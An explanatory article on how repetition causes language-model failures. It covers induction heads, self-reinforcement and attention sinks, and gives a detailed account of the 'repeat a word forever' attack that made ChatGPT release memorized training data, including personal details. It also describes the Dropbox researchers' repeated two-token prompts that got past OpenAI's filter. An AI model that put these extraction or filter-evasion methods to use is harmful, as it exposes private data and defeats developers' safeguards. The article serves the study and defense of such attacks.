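# Repetition as a cause of failure in language models

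## How a language model handles repeated text

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots, coding agents and reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, all run on language models. These systems can fail when something repeats. A chatbot told to repeat one word output passages of its training data, prompts with hundreds of similar examples overrode safety training, and agents have repeatedly retried the same failed action. Whether these failures share a cause is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how a model predicts the next word.

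### Tokens, attention and the choice of the next word

A model reads and writes tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. The typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, and most are complete words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

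$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's predicted distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model's context is everything it conditions on at a given step. This includes the model's own earlier output, so a phrase the model wrote affects the next prediction much as a phrase from the user would.

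Earlier tokens influence the prediction through attention. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads. At every position, a head computes a query (roughly, what information would be useful there), a key (a description of the information available there) and a value (the information passed on). The head scores the current query against the keys of the positions so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head always gives weight to at least one position.

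An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A common explanation is that an attention head must assign its weight to some token even when none is relevant (reviewed in Su, Zhang and colleagues, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, 2026).

How the program picks a token from the distribution is a separate matter from how the model computes it, and for repetition the choice makes an enormous difference. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The main alternative is to sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature to control how much randomness enters. If $u_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability at temperature $t$ is

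$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between token probabilities. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are, and in this example it falls from about 1.5 bits to 1.2. A model that is nearly certain of its next token has an entropy close to zero.

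### Pretraining and what comes after

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a body of text, mostly web pages. Modern models train on trillions of tokens in this stage, called pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes the usual two-part remedy. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example requests with suitable responses. Preference fine-tuning then adjusts it toward responses that people favor, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this second step.

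Both stages adjust the weights that pretraining produced, and the assistant still predicts one token at a time. Several of the failures in later sections look like pretraining behavior persisting in the assistant.

"Repetition" can mean three easily confused things. Repetition in the input is repeated material that someone places in the context, such as one word written many times or a long series of similar examples. Repetition in the output is what the model itself repeats in its writing or actions, and it becomes a loop when the model keeps returning to the same content without progress. Repetition in the training data means that the same words or documents recur in the corpus.

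In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetitive output. When they selectively dropped the attention to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that what a model learns from repeated training text changes how it later writes. It does not rule out other causes inside the trained network, such as a circuit that copies text.

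### Induction heads

Language models can pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Each worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that much of this ability comes from a simple mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. It needs a partner in an earlier layer. Take the sequence A B C A:

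1. The partner head copies into each position a note of the token just before it. The position holding B now carries the information "preceded by A", and the position holding C carries "preceded by B".
2. The model has reached the second A. The induction head searches for a position marked "preceded by A" and finds the one holding B.
3. The head attends to that position, copies B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

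If the model then writes B, the sequence becomes A B C A B. The same rule now predicts C, then A, then B again, and this cycle continues unless another part of the network outweighs the rule.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads using a random string of tokens, repeated once. They classed a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's probability.

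"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents stronger evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models than in large ones. The heads appear abruptly, early in training, just as models become much better at using their context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off also reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the paper presents the general claim as a hypothesis.

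Later work supports part of this claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on predicting synthetic token sequences with every induction head disabled. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect, so induction heads are necessary for this kind of pattern matching, at least in smaller models. Learning a task from demonstrations may require more than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, though it finds the two types correlated.

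### How researchers first measured repetitive output

The systematic study of loops began with models that are now obsolete. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human-written ones. Sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities reduced the figure to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent.

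The model was the same in both conditions, so greedy decoding clearly caused much of the problem. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely next word, and human writing does not. Holtzman and colleagues measured this difference with perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. It was 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for the greedy output. They also found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, a phrase became more probable each time it repeated, which they called a positive feedback loop.

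In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how a phrase's probability rises each time it appears in the context, an effect they named self-reinforcement. They found this puzzling because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. They trained their 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, so the model could hardly have been imitating its training text directly.

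Instead of waiting for loops to occur, Xu and colleagues built them. They took a sentence, repeated it 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. With "I love oranges", for instance, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after one "I love" with its probability when the full sentence had already appeared once, twice or fifty times. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and tracked three quantities:

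- the average probability of the tokens in each copy;
- the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the first copy;
- the share that had both become more probable and become the model's top choice, which is the share greedy decoding would reproduce.

A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets. With more copies, all three measures rose almost continuously, then leveled off.

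Sentences that the model already found likely were the most affected. Ordinary sentences rose faster than random strings and reached a high ceiling after a few repeats. When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the likelier groups again ended higher. This explains why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It writes high-probability sentences, which are the ones most susceptible to self-reinforcement, and then it takes the top choice at every step, so no random draw ever breaks the pattern. (The same paper introduced a training method against the effect, called DITTO.)

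These older results come from small models, and one of them did not hold in larger ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on two model families, with models of up to 65 billion parameters. Self-reinforcement appeared at every size. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Random strings also reached a probability near 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had earlier found a weaker effect for them. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and more training data account for the difference.

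One proposed explanation for the effect is that words often recur in ordinary text. In a Wikipedia corpus of 5.7 billion tokens, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. An article about whales, for example, keeps using the word "whale". A model that raises the probability of words it has just seen is therefore predicting correctly, but the same tendency causes trouble when it extends to whole sentences, which people rarely repeat. The effect can therefore be strong despite the 0.02% figure.

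The effect has since been found in models very different from GPT-2. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test on two models that listen and speak at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often both models said it.

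Self-reinforcement has a limit, though. More repetition makes a model more likely to continue repeating, but it can also make the repeated word less likely in a new sentence that follows. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, placed up to 30 copies of a noun in the context and measured the noun's probability at two points. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose and then flattened, as the work of Xu and colleagues would suggest. Inside a new sentence after the copies, it rose at first and then fell. In one model with 14 billion parameters, the noun's average probability there peaked at 0.223 after three copies and fell to 0.065 after thirty. All 13 models that Wang tested this way showed a drop.

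### Failing to continue and failing to stop

Some language models, told to repeat one word forever, do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. This is called divergence. It is unexpected because induction heads and self-reinforcement both favor continuing the repetition. In the sequence A A A A, every match that an induction head can find points to another A. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) connects divergence to attention sinks and reports that in the middle layers, repeated tokens draw about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

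Models can also fail in the opposite way, by looping when nobody asked them to. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but a great deal in reasoning models at low temperature. As a loop went on, the models assigned a higher probability to continuing it, as Holtzman and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Agents can also get stuck retrying a failed action. In a looser sense, a model also fails to stop when it reads hundreds of demonstrations of harmful answers and supplies another, since it continues the same way of answering in new words.

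## The chatbot that released training data when told to repeat a word

In July 2023 researchers discovered a flaw in ChatGPT that appeared when they told it to repeat a word forever. Given the word "poem", it wrote "poem" several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word, including an email signature with a real person's contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the chatbot was releasing its training data. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in August and published 90 days later.

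### Recognizing training data in the output

A model has extractably memorized a training passage if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce the passage exactly. Discoverable memorization is easier to test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. This test requires the training data, which an outsider usually lacks.

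A model can meet the definition without having memorized a passage if the prompt already contains it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat texts exactly. It succeeded on 70.1% of texts from its training data and 70.6% of texts from elsewhere, so its success was not evidence of memorization. The ChatGPT result does not have this problem, because a prompt made of the word "poem" contains none of the passages ChatGPT produced.

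OpenAI has never published the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model in question, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by merging four large public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection. They indexed it with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a passage as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. They counted output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) that appeared verbatim in the collection. To choose that threshold, they looked for accidental overlap in news articles written after one of the largest datasets was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded trivial matches such as lists of numbers.

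A match of this kind proves that the text was on the web, but is only indirect evidence that OpenAI trained on it. Still, some matches included randomly generated identifiers, such as a bitcoin address, that no model could have produced by chance. The method's larger error is that it misses any training text absent from the collection, so the published counts are lower bounds. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the collection contained only 70.

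### What came out

The chatbot had looked safe under ordinary prompting. Nasr and colleagues first prompted it with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, a method that works well on base models, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a 50-token passage copied from training data, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. Telling the chatbot to repeat a word raised its rate roughly 150 times, to around 3%, and to more than 5% in the strongest configuration.

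The researchers spent about $200 to extract over 10,000 unique passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports 27,171 for the same cost. The passages included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and abstracts of research papers. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters.

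More than 93% of the passages came out only once, which suggests that the model had memorized many more. Good–Turing estimation uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. It implies that the chatbot had memorized at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues considered this far too low, because the method had badly underestimated a much smaller open model until they had much more data. They guessed that the total was hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT's memorization follows the same curve as the smaller model's.

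The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal data, including names with birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, then looked up each candidate in their collection to exclude invented ones. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, and finds them in 9.5%. The researchers had deliberately provoked this output, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would have seen personal data.

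The amount of training data the model released depended heavily on the word. "Company" produced over 164 times as much as "know". Some words rarely caused the model to diverge, and others caused it to diverge into text that was seldom memorized. The word could also affect the kind of text released, since prompts containing "book" or "poem" yielded novels and poems.

The prompt worked only when the word was a single token. When asked to repeat a longer word, the chatbot either kept repeating it or declined. Nasr and colleagues could measure this more closely in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because users can see its token probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. Self-reinforcement predicts the result for the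 longer words, but the result for one-token words is the opposite of what it predicts. Both results are compatible with the earlier experiments of Xu and colleagues, who repeated whole sentences and stopped at 100 copies.

### The first explanation of the divergence

Nasr and colleagues suggested a tentative explanation for the collapse. During pretraining, developers join many unrelated documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them. The text before a marker does not help to predict the text after it, so the model learns to disregard the earlier text. Users cannot insert this marker because OpenAI blocks it. The researchers suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect, causing the model to disregard the instruction and begin a new document.

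They looked for signs of this in LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges. They compared the last layer's attention query at each repeated token with its query at the beginning-of-text marker, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The queries quickly came to resemble the marker's as the repetitions accumulated, but this didn't happen in ordinary generated text.

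This is suggestive, but LLaMA 7B did not output training data when it diverged. The resemblance may therefore explain why a model abandons its task, but not why it then outputs memorized text. It also doesn't explain why repeating words of two or three tokens has such a different effect. The next section covers later work on attention circuits that investigates this question further.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, examined the moment between the end of the repetition and the start of the memorized text. They gave 500 repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B, a base model, and 78% of the prompts led to divergence. A spike in entropy lasting several tokens preceded memorized text. When the model wrote nonsense or kept repeating, the entropy was usually lower or the spike shorter. Ko and colleagues concluded that the spike is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of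 leak.

Repetition was a poor way to produce such leaks. In the researchers' comparison of methods, it drew a 50-token verbatim match from Llama 2 in one of 500 attempts (0.2%). Prompts of 20 random tokens succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, and prompts they had optimized for high entropy succeeded in 22.2%. Confusion therefore seems to matter more than repetition as such. Repetition may also have gained so little because the Llama 2 model tested was a base model, which has no chatbot behavior to escape from. However, repetition produced no verbatim matches from three open chat models, so its success against ChatGPT looks like the exception.

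### Why models memorize, and the role of duplicates

A model predicts a passage that occurs only once in its pretraining data mainly from general knowledge of the language. When a passage occurs hundreds of times, storing it word for word helps the model predict it, and each copy pushes the weights further toward doing so. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplication among the few factors known to make memorization more likely. Nasr and colleagues saw the effect in GPT-Neo 6B, whose training data is public. Passages with many duplicates were easier to extract, and the model was also more likely to complete them when given their openings.

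Training on the same dataset several times has a similar effect. In one set of models, those trained for more passes over their data leaked a larger share of it. Nasr and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo this way, which would help explain why it leaked more than any other model they studied. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to settle the question.

The influence of duplicates is clearest when a model writes with no prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the output of three open models with their full training data, in four pairings of model and dataset. When given only a start-of-document marker, the models in three of the four pairings reproduced about as much training text as when given the opening of a real training document, or more. Most of this text was licenses, code and templates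 that occur many times in the data. The models copied much less when prompted with everyday sentences. The longest copied stretch then averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 for the openings of training documents.

This condition is very close to the state that Nasr and colleagues think a long repetition puts a model into. If they are right, a diverging model should mostly produce heavily duplicated boilerplate. ChatGPT did produce a good deal of it, including software licenses and alphabetical lists of countries. But it also produced many different passages that came out only once, which their account does not predict.

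Removing duplicates before training, the obvious remedy, achieves little when done roughly. Pythia, a family of open models, includes one set trained on the original data and another trained on a deduplicated copy. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, deduplication lowered the estimated number of extractable sequences only from 4.37 million to 4.15 million, and the share of output that was memorized rose from 0.45% to 0.58%. Nasr and colleagues attribute the small benefit to coarse deduplication but do not explain the rise.

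Near-duplicates are hard to deal with in other ways too. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model, describes a training method called Goldfish loss, which prevents memorization by leaving some tokens of each passage out of the training signal. The method selects those tokens from the exact wording and layout of the 50 tokens before them, so identical copies have identical gaps. If two copies of a book break their lines in different places, the gaps fall in different places, and the model can learn from one copy what the other withheld. (Duplicated data can also make a model weaker in general, which is a separate reason to remove it.)

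### How safety training hid the memorized text

The low rate under ordinary prompting does not show that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized very little. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that the model had written out under the repetition prompt, gave it each one without the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while its sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%.

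OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, yet both had memorized the same passages. The passages must therefore have come from pretraining and survived fine-tuning. Pretraining is often orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning, and models forget memorized text slowly. Fine-tuning changed the chatbot's usual response to a message, so that it answered the user instead of continuing the document as a base model would. The chat format also made memorized text harder to extract, because the user's text arrives as a finished message and the model starts a new reply.

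Stronger evidence comes from reversing the safety training. In the 2025 work, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 passages they had already extracted, so that it would again continue a text instead of answering. When given short Wikipedia snippets, the original chatbot produced output that was 0.08% memorized text. Fine-tuning raised this to about 17%, and raised GPT-4's share from 0.6% to about 11%. Almost none of the memorized text was in the fine-tuning examples, so the models could not have learned it from them.

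*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extends this to newer models and to books. Its researchers fine-tuned models, including Gemini, only on the works of the novelist Haruki Murakami, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced long passages from some of those books verbatim.

A low leakage score for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it has memorized little. Nasr and colleagues recommended that developers also test the base model. Outsiders could not do that here because OpenAI had not released the base model.

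### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI responded by blocking the prompts. ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*. OpenAI also filtered out prompts that repeated a single token many times.

Repeated two-token sequences can also cause divergence, although the second filter was based on a published finding that only single tokens do. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how security researchers at Dropbox filled prompts with thousands of copies of a two-token sequence, which the filter let through. GPT-3.5 replied to one of these prompts with text from the manual of a programming tool. GPT-4 replied to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis, though Nasr and colleagues' repetition prompts had not worked on it.

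Both examples are convincing cases of divergence but only modest leaks of training data. In a sentence-by-sentence comparison, the longest match with the manual was 43 tokens, a little short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required but well above the 25 they had found by accident. Genesis is among the most widely copied texts, and GPT-4 did not produce the passage every time.

The apparent conflict over multi-token sequences may arise because Nasr and colleagues mostly had the model write the repetitions, whereas Dropbox put them in the prompt. When the Dropbox researchers instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it wrote over 10,700 tokens of the phrase without diverging, consistent with the earlier result.

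Dropbox reported its findings on January 24, 2024. By January 29, OpenAI was also blocking repeated multi-token sequences and had added a time limit for very long-running requests. These measures made this attack harder, but filtering prompts doesn't remove the memorized text from the model's weights or the model's tendency to diverge.

### Tests on later models

Most of the later evidence comes from Google's models. Nasr and colleagues ran 3,750 repetition prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, and the leaked text came from 23 documents. Google then applied the same test to its next models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), using 125 different single-token characters. The table below shows these results alongside those for two open models. The units in the last column vary, so only the Gemini rows are directly comparable.

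| Model | Share of attempts that diverged | Memorized text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 85% | under 0.05% of cases | Nasr and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 0.2% of attempts | Ko and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens after divergence | Nasr and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of text after divergence | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 models | about 59% | about 0.2% of text after divergence | *Gemini 2.5* |

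Divergence is common in all of these models and became more frequent in the successors to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but leakage did not rise with it. The text that the newer Gemini models leaked was often boilerplate code or web content, and many attempts failed because the model refused or misunderstood the request. Divergence and memorization are therefore separate problems, since a model can diverge easily while leaking almost no training data.

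Leakage may be low partly because newer models memorize less. Google gave its models the first 50 tokens of passages from over 700,000 training documents, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models completed far fewer passages than earlier models had. If Google ran this test on the chat versions, safety training could account for some of the drop, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a more thorough fix. Google trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. The same kind of test, on about a million samples, detected no memorization in this model but found some in every ordinary Gemma model.

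A low average can still hide near-complete recall of a particular work. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) tested four commercial models in late summer 2025 by asking them to continue the first Harry Potter novel from a short opening. Without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. With its safeguards bypassed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. None of the tests involved repeating a word, so blocking requests to do that would not have prevented the extraction.

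There is very little evidence on how repetition itself affects OpenAI's newer models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) includes a small trial in which Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged while GPT-5-mini kept repeating, but the researchers did not check the output for training data. There appears to be no public test of repeated-word prompts on any model released in 2026.

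## Why one repeated word disrupts attention

Nasr and colleagues noticed that a long run of one token comes to resemble the beginning-of-text marker inside LLaMA 7B. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, by Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, traced this resemblance to a circuit that normally creates the attention sink at the start of a text. A long run of one token activates the circuit by mistake, and each repeated token then attracts attention as if it were the first.

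### How a model creates an attention sink

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, the 2023 paper that named the attention sink, measured how much attention the first token received in inputs of 4,096 tokens. In all but the two lowest layers, that token often received more than half of the total. Removing the initial tokens badly damaged the model's performance.

Besides attention, each layer of a model has a second component, called an MLP, which processes every position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in a token's internal state (the list of numbers the model carries for that token) and adds something to that state. In Llama 2 7B, the circuit that Yona and colleagues found has three steps:

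1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. But a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token has to give all its attention to itself. Its output therefore looks different from that of later tokens, and a single neuron can separate the two kinds perfectly.
2. Two neurons in the second layer, which the researchers call sink neurons, respond to this mark. They add very large numbers to the first token's internal state.
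3. Heads in later layers give the enlarged token much of their attention.

The third step depends more on direction than on size. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is smaller than the average key but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high score. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the enlarged state has almost the same direction whatever the input, and that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the enlargement.

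Llama 2 encodes position by rotating queries and keys. This affects how tokens are compared but leaves their values unchanged, so the model has no direct label for the first position. The first attention layer instead detects a token with no other tokens to attend to, which is normally the first one.

### Why a long run looks like a first token

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. If every token is the same, every value is the same, so the average equals that value whatever the weights are. The hundredth "poem" in a text made only of "poem" therefore gets the same output as a "poem" on its own. A comment under the LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* compares this to someone who wrongly concludes that he is alone in a bar because everyone there looks like him.

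Gu and colleagues proved the exact version of this result before the circuit was known. In a text made of one repeated token, models that encode position only when comparing queries with keys give every token the same internal state in every layer, so if the first token's state becomes enlarged, every other token's does too.

They also measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of the attention on average in sequences of 64 tokens. In ordinary text this share was 92% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 99% for Llama 3. When the sequence was a single token repeated, the share was zero in all three, because attention was split among 64 equally enlarged tokens. In GPT-2 XL it fell only from 77% to 62%. That model adds to each token a learned vector for its position, so copies of the same token differ. When the researchers swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions,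 the sink moved to the fifth token.

A real prompt usually starts with a marker and an instruction, so the repeated tokens are not alone in the context. Theorem 4.1 of Yona and colleagues covers this case. When a fixed prefix is followed by copies of one token, the internal state at the last copy converges, as the number of copies grows without limit, to the state the model would produce given that token alone.

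A model's next prediction depends only on the final internal state at the last position. As a run of "poem" grows, the prediction therefore approaches the one the model would make after a single "poem" with nothing before it. In the limit, neither the instruction nor the earlier repetition has any influence. This may explain how divergence can eventually overcome self-reinforcement. Once the run is long enough, the model increasingly treats the last copy as the first word of a new text, and few texts start by repeating one word.

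The theorem builds on two earlier results. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that softmax must spread attention out as a text gets longer. If the scores in a head differ by at most $\delta$, no token among $n$ can receive a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$.

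A simple calculation shows how this dilutes a prompt's instruction. Suppose the prefix has $k$ tokens, the repeated token occurs $n$ times, and each prefix token scores at most $d$ higher than a repeated one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so one prefix token counts for at most $e^d$ repeated tokens. The prefix's share of the attention is then

$$\text{prefix share}\le\frac{k e^{d}}{k e^{d}+n}$$

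With $k=20$ and $d=2$, the whole prefix gets at most as much attention as $20\times 7.39\approx 148$ repeated tokens. Its share of attention is therefore at most 148/1,148, or about 13%, after 1,000 repeats, and at most about 1.5% after 10,000.

As the prefix's share of attention shrinks, the rest goes to copies of one value, so the head's output moves toward that of a lone token. Yona and colleagues extend this result to a model with many layers, using the fact that each layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor. Later layers also attend to the early copies, which still carry some influence from the prefix, but their combined effect shrinks too.

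The number of repeats this takes depends heavily on $d$. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The average gap was about 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, and in one head it reached 32.7. With $d=5.7$, the prefix's share would be at most about 86% after 1,000 repeats and 37% after 10,000, and the true share could be much lower. Experiments are therefore needed to find how many repeats it takes to get close to the result the theorem establishes for long runs.

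The same reasoning may explain why the ChatGPT prompt worked only with single-token words. When a two-token word is repeated, each position averages two different values, so the result matches neither token on its own. This is an inference, because the theorem covers only runs of one token. It also does not explain why some two-token sequences made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge in Dropbox's tests. Input that does not repeat exactly can also trigger the circuit, so filters that look for repeated input will miss some cases.

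### Experiments on the circuit

Yona and colleagues first checked whether the convergence happens at realistic lengths. They compared the first attention layer's output for a lone token with its output for the same token repeated up to 500 times after a start marker and a short prefix. The two outputs visibly converged for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The repeated tokens' internal states also grew in size with the number of copies, approaching the size of the start marker's state.

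To test whether the sink neurons cause this growth, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero. The enlarged states shrank sharply, both for the start marker and for tokens repeated 1,200 times. This is good evidence that the same neurons act in both cases. Yona and colleagues found such neurons in four models, but the number of repeats needed to create a sink varied widely:

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
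|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | one, in the third layer |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | two, in the second layer |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | two, in the second layer |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | two, in the second layer |

The researchers designed a patch that leaves the first token alone, because switching the neurons off entirely would also remove the normal sink at the start of the text. While the model reads a prompt, the patch records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where the neuron normally does not create a sink. It then copies that value to all later positions and holds the neuron at the same level for each token the model generates, so only the first token can become enlarged.

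The evidence that the patch stops divergence is two example prompts on Llama 1, too few to estimate how often it works. The patch does not change how softmax averages values, so a long enough run still converges to a lone token. If the patch does work reliably, the sink neurons must matter more than the theorem alone suggests, and at the lengths tested they would cause most of the harm by turning a partial resemblance into a large change in attention. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch does not fully remove the underlying weakness.

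They also checked whether the patch affects ordinary performance, using five standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
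| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That description is reasonable for the two Llama models, although Llama 1 lost almost two points on TruthfulQA. Mistral's scores also fell only slightly, but they fell on all five benchmarks. None of the benchmarks involves generating long passages, where a damaged attention sink would probably do the most harm.

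### Later evidence from other models

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the first step more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as a first token must. If isolation creates a sink, this token should become one. The share of heads that treated it as a sink rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2, and from near zero to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 4% to 15%.

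Applying the change in only the first three layers reproduced at least 90% of the effect in every model. Applying it in the first layer alone was nearly as effective in Mistral and Pythia but did very little in Llama 2. This complicates the original account, in which the first attention layer marks the token. In Llama 2, a mark made there seems to need reinforcement from the next layer or two.

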